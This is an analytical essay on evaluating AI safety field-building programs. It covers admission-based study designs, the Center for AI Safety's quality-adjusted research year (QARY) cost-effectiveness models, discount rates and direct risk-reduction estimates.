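The assumption fails if admission doesn't follow a single score. At MATS, Kidd says, mentors choose their own fellows and the staff only help. A commenter from ML4Good said the organization sometimes sets an absolute standard and bases the cohort's size on how many applicants meet it. Researchers could still study that cutoff, provided the staff don't adjust scores to get a favorite candidate over it.

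Randomizing is the most reliable option. A program with 20 places left and 40 applicants it can't rank could draw lots, so that only chance separated those admitted from those rejected. Kidd objects that even slightly weaker fellows would waste the time of mentors, who are volunteers and scarcer than good applicants, at a time when he thinks every cohort counts. This is a strong objection to randomizing among all applicants, but a weaker one to a lottery among applicants the mentors rate equally. Some commenters still thought it would be unfair to turn away a top candidate by chance.

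Small samples limit all three designs. Suppose a program compares 30 people it admitted with 30 near misses, and about half of each group enter the field. The 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 25 percentage points. A program that raised people's chances by 15 points could easily appear to have no effect. With 300 people in each group, the margin falls to 8 points, which is why Thomas-Walters recommends pooling several programs. The pooled result would describe the average program. A regression discontinuity would need even more people because it also has to estimate the slopes.

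Rejected applicants may also join another program. Suppose 60% of admitted applicants enter the field, compared with 45% of those narrowly rejected, but a third of the narrowly rejected got into an equally good fellowship elsewhere. The 15-point gap is the effect of being admitted to this program when others exist. If the rejected applicants who found another place are otherwise like the rest, the effect of a fellowship compared with none is 15 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 22.5 points. A donor deciding whether to fund fellowships at all would want the 22.5-point estimate, though the 15-point gap may matter more to one deciding whether to fund one more program.

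Neither a cutoff nor a lottery among borderline applicants would measure a program's effect on its best participants, who may matter most. MATS has called it plausible that between one and five people account for most of a round's impact, and the ML4Good commenter said something similar about the top three in a group of fifteen. Thomas-Walters replies that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make more difference to borderline applicants. This is plausible for getting a job but less convincing for founding an organization, since a strong researcher might need a particular mentor or colleague to do that. Counting jobs would also give a founder the same weight as any other employee.

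Privacy is a more practical problem. Applicants gave their details for an admission decision, so a program may need new consent or a documented legal basis before it studies their careers. For future rounds, a checkbox on the application form might be enough. Kidd also considers 6 to 18 months a long time to wait for results, given how fast AI is advancing. But that much time has already passed for people who applied to the early rounds of MATS, so a study could now measure any effect admission had on their first jobs.

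## Can impact be measured in research years?

Even with a perfect study of careers, a funder would still need a way to judge whether a course that produces three extra PhD students does more for safety than a conference event that persuades one professor to change topic. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published cost-effectiveness models it had commissioned to help it choose between programs like these.

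*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* applies the models to three events for working researchers, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies them to four student programs. The modelers call the results a starting point for discussion and warn that the Center does not necessarily endorse all the numbers. They describe the assumptions as "first-pass guesses", most of them made "following a short moment of thought".

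### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist of average ability in the machine learning community. The scientist is at peak productivity, does the work now, stays in the AI profession, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to protect AI systems from inputs designed to fool them.

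The modelers weighted other work above or below this. For example, they gave professors a weight of 10, and engineers and PhD students a weight of 0.1. They therefore valued one hour of a professor's research as much as ten hours of a similar scientist's or a hundred of an engineer's.

For each participant, the formula is:

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt

Here *s* is the weight for the person's role and *a* is their ability. The other terms can change over the 60 years: *h* is the amount of research labor, *r* the relevance of the topic, *p* productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* the time discount, and *q* the probability that the person is still in AI. The modelers add up the QARYs of all participants, subtract what the same people would have produced without the program, and divide by the cost in millions of dollars.

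The subtraction accounts for what would have happened without the program, which is an advantage over a head count or a placement rate. But nobody had measured that, so the modelers had to assume it.

The simplest example is a $100,000 program for 100 average researchers. Without the program, each researcher would spend 60 years on topics with no relevance to safety. With it, the relevance of their work rises to 0.01, or 1% of the relevance of adversarial robustness, and nothing else changes. Each researcher then produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs instead of zero, so the program produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million. The result is the same whether all 100 people move 1% of their work to adversarial robustness or one person switches completely.

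### The NeurIPS social

The Center's social at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, cost about $5,200. The modelers began with the 0.6 QARYs per person from the simple example and adjusted that figure in stages.

| What the estimate takes into account | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and expected attendance | 180 | 34,000 |
| + attendees' roles | 400 | 77,000 |
| + ability and topic relevance | 2,100 | 394,000 |
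| + productivity, leaving AI and time discounting | 150 | 29,000 |

We can roughly reproduce these figures. A commenter who ran the code found about 310 attendees, who counted as 680 scientists because so many were professors. The average relevance of their research rose from 0.206 to 0.257 after the social. Over 60 years, that gives 680 × 0.0514 × 60, or about 2,100 QARYs. The last stage divides this by 14, so a 60-year career counts as about 4.3 years and the total falls to 150.

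The commenter was surprised that a social could be worth about 0.5 QARYs per attendee. The modelers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, so the figure sounds absurd if we imagine every attendee doing an extra six months of safety research. But if one professor permanently left an irrelevant topic for one with a relevance of 10, that alone would be worth about 10 × 10 × 4.3 = 430 QARYs. A one-in-three chance of causing that move would account for almost the whole estimate, and while those odds seem optimistic for one evening, the estimate isn't ridiculous.

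The same commenter noticed that the code divided the total gain in relevance among 400 people but simulated about 312 on average. If that is a mistake, the published benefit is about a fifth too low, which is minor compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

### Comparing programs

| Program | Cost per participant | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $15 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $200 | 3,300 |
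| Trojan Detection Challenge, a research competition | $300 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $2,100 | 340 |
| Directly funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $2,300 | 140 |
| Directly funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 35 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $6,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $80,000 | 4.7 |

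The costs per participant for the four student programs are approximate, because they come from working backward from the first stage of the calculation.

By head count, the workshop, which had about 590 attendees in the commenter's run of the code, looks almost twice as good as the social, and the social looks about six times as good as MLSS, which had about 55 students. In the models, however, the social is about nine times as valuable per dollar as the workshop and 1,500 times as valuable as MLSS. The funded scientist counts the same in a head count as someone who spent ten minutes at the social, but in the models that scientist's year is worth 84 QARYs. The modelers assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic with a relevance of 10. Multiplying these gives 100, which discounting and slightly lower productivity reduce to 84.

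However, most of the gap between the social and MLSS comes from cost. MLSS cost about 400 times as much per person, while the QARYs per person differ only about fourfold. Ranking the seven programs by participants per dollar gives the same order as ranking them by QARYs per dollar, so an organization that published its costs next to its head counts would give donors much of this information. Participants per dollar is a poor guide for the funded scientist, who costs far more per person than any of the programs but still produces more QARYs per dollar than three of them.

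The comparison with direct funding also depends on how long the benefits last. The modelers assumed that the scientist goes back to irrelevant work when the money runs out, but that the social changes people's research for the rest of their careers. If the scientist also stayed on the new topic, the grant would be worth roughly 430 QARYs, or 860 per $1 million, and only the social and the workshop would do better.

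The figure of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million applies to an event costing $5,200. The modelers expect socials to scale poorly, so spending $1 million on them would probably produce fewer. They also calculated that the workshop would still produce 250 of its 360 QARYs without $75,000 of its prize money. That $75,000 therefore added an estimated 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, which is less than half the workshop's average.

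### Where did the relevance figures come from?

The results depend heavily on topic relevance, and the evidence for the relevance estimates is weak. The modelers asked practitioners which topics they thought participants worked on before and after each program, then applied the Center's own views of how relevant those topics were.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, was about finding hidden backdoors in models, a topic the Center gives a relevance of 10. The modelers assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered were equally likely to be working already on backdoors or on something with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They then assumed that the competition moved 2% of the entrants' later research to backdoors, raising the average to 5.15.

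They also modeled an imaginary competition on making AI systems less inclined to seek power, a topic the Center gives a relevance of 100. The prize fund is $15,000 smaller and the same 2% of research moves, but the benefit rises from 26 QARYs to 490. Someone who thought the two topics equally important would reject nearly all of that increase. The modelers say that plausible views about relevance could change a program's estimated impact more than 1,000-fold.

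Another commenter asked where the numbers of "conversions" to safety research came from. The modelers explained the process, called it far from perfect and said they would prefer to survey participants before and after a program. They added that conversions matter less for comparing these programs with each other, because the assumed changes in relevance differ only about twofold, while cost per participant differs about 20-fold and average role weight about sevenfold.

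The commenter still couldn't see why the practitioners believed their numbers, and pointed out that the ranking could change if workshops produced 100 times as many conversions as socials. That objection seems right, because the twofold difference is itself based on the practitioners' guesses and so can't show that errors in those guesses are unimportant.

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* proposes a better method, which is to compare participants' research records before and after the program with those of a control population. This would measure changes in research topic as well as in job. Three years later, *Do AI safety talent programmes work* found no published comparison group for any of the 17 programs it examined.

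### The research discount rate

The models discount future research by 20% a year, so a year of research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth of a year done today (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Eight years is about how long a student entering the third year of college might take to finish a PhD.

The modelers justify the 20% rate by pointing out that new areas of machine learning often grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have more influence. They think that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, had started a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. They consider even a 30% rate plausible.

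This is a good reason to value early work in a small, fast-growing field, but a weaker reason to apply the same discount rate for 60 years. The later decades hardly affect the total, though, because at 20% almost 90% of the value of a steady career falls in its first ten years.

Some people think the most useful safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts, so later work could be worth more. The modelers reply that current language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking that researchers can study. But if research became 20% *more* valuable each year, a year of research today would be worth only 0.23 years of research done eight years from now. Switching the discount rate from 20% to -20% therefore changes the relative value of that future research about 26-fold.

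This matters most in comparisons between students and professionals, because students do their research later. With the standard adjustments, the Trojan Detection Challenge scores slightly higher than undergraduate stipends (390 QARYs per $1 million against 340). Without the adjustments for productivity, people leaving AI and time, the stipends score much higher, at 18,000 against 5,500. The stipends do best when the discount rate is very low.

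A fixed deadline would lower the estimated impact of student programs even more than a discount rate would. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* describes a calculator that counts a person's safety career only until the forecast arrival of artificial general intelligence. Under one set of forecasts, a student graduating in May 2029 would have only about 3.6 working years. A program for high school students would then have very little time to have an impact.

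### Converting AI Safety Camp's results

Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that the camp spent roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. In a discussion of the assessment, one of its authors tried to convert this into QARYs by assuming that each recruit costs $30,000 and contributes ten quality-adjusted, time-discounted years. This gave 333 QARYs per $1 million, which is close to the Center's estimate of 340 for undergraduate stipends. The author thought it was similar to the Center's estimate for MLSS, which is actually 19.

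Ten discounted years is a lot to assume. At a 20% discount rate, even an endless career is worth only 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 years if every other weight is 1. To reach ten, the weights for a recruit's role, ability and topic relevance would have to multiply to at least two.

Another commenter pointed out the limit of five and that engineers count for only a tenth as much as scientists. The author then recalculated using ten working years, worth about 4.5 after discounting, and assumed that half the recruits became scientists and the rest contributed nothing. This gave about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before the recruits started work would roughly halve that, to 38.

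But this correction leaves out topic relevance. If the recruits worked on a topic the Center gives a relevance of 10, such as backdoors, the estimate would be 750 per $1 million, or about 380 with the delay. The original 333 could be about right or almost ten times too high. We can't settle this from the assessment, because Arb did not measure the quality of the recruits' research.

### What does the unit leave out?

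QARYs cover only technical safety research. They exclude work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, so a program that helped someone write a good AI law would score zero. The unit therefore doesn't suit much of GovAI's work or BlueDot's governance courses. This limit also affects the Atlas Fellowship, which had broader aims than AI safety. The fellowship's low score is especially uncertain because its organizers were too busy to discuss the assumptions, though the modelers say they leaned toward optimism to compensate.

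The models also leave out interactions between programs. A stipend might be useful only to students who have already taken a course, and the course might achieve little without stipends afterward. Estimating each program's impact separately could miss the value of having both, or count the same career twice.

Another problem is that the QARY formula counts human labor but has no term for AI labor. If AI systems do more of the research, one scientist directing them might produce as much in a year as a whole team did before. The role weights could also become outdated, for example if AI took over most engineering work but people still had to choose the research questions. It's less clear how the discount rate should change. Cheap AI research in the future might make today's human research less valuable, or more valuable if today's work determines how well people can supervise those AI systems.

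### Estimating the reduction in risk directly

The modelers considered estimating how much each program lowers the risk of extinction. That would let them compare very different programs, including policy work, but it would require strong assumptions about how research improves safety. They preferred QARYs because organizations can more easily collect evidence on how many people a program reaches and what those people work on, and can see those things change sooner.

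*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* tries to estimate impact directly, using a unit called the microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. One of its models, which it describes as "extremely naive and simple", estimates that one additional safety career prevents 49 microdooms. A second model assumes that 350 people are together already reducing the risk by ten percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, and divides that assumed total by 350 to get an average of 286 microdooms each.

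An average like this also overstates what one more person would add. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* explains that 500 researchers would probably be much more than half as likely as 1,000 to prevent a disaster. The commenter suggests assuming instead that risk falls by a fixed percentage each time total quality-adjusted effort doubles.

The calculator with the AGI deadline works similarly, with a default reduction of 5% per doubling, but nobody has measured the true figure. Its creator says this assumption almost entirely determines whether the field's roughly 1,100 researchers reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.03 or 3 percentage points. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* added that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm. One suggested fix was to assume a 90% chance that each doubling cuts risk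 by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%, which gives an expected reduction of 8% per doubling, though this is still a guess.

The range is even wider in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026. Its low estimate is 830 years of life saved per researcher, and its median estimate is 5 million. Much of the difference comes from the assumed effect of the research, which is a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1% in the low case and a 50% chance of reducing it by 5% in the median case.

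QARYs only partly avoid this problem. When the Center gives one topic 100 times the relevance of another, it is presumably judging that an hour on the first reduces risk about 100 times as much. But this assumption is in a separate term and the code is public, so readers who disagree can put in their own weights and see whether the ranking changes.

### Have people used the models?

The modelers wrote in 2023 that the models had already helped them evaluate programs. By then the Center had replaced MLSS with Introduction to ML Safety, which they expected to be more cost-effective. A reader later asked whether the results had changed the Center's choice of programs or whether it still used the approach, but no one answered in the public discussion. QARYs don't appear among the main counts in the Center's 2023 and 2024 reviews.

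In April 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) linked to the student analysis in an advertisement for a co-founder of a new project supporting AI safety groups. The advertisement described such groups as among the most promising kinds of field-building but gave no QARY estimate for them. The modelers had invited people who disagreed with them to publish their own models, and the AI Safety Camp conversion is one of the few public attempts to apply QARYs to another program.
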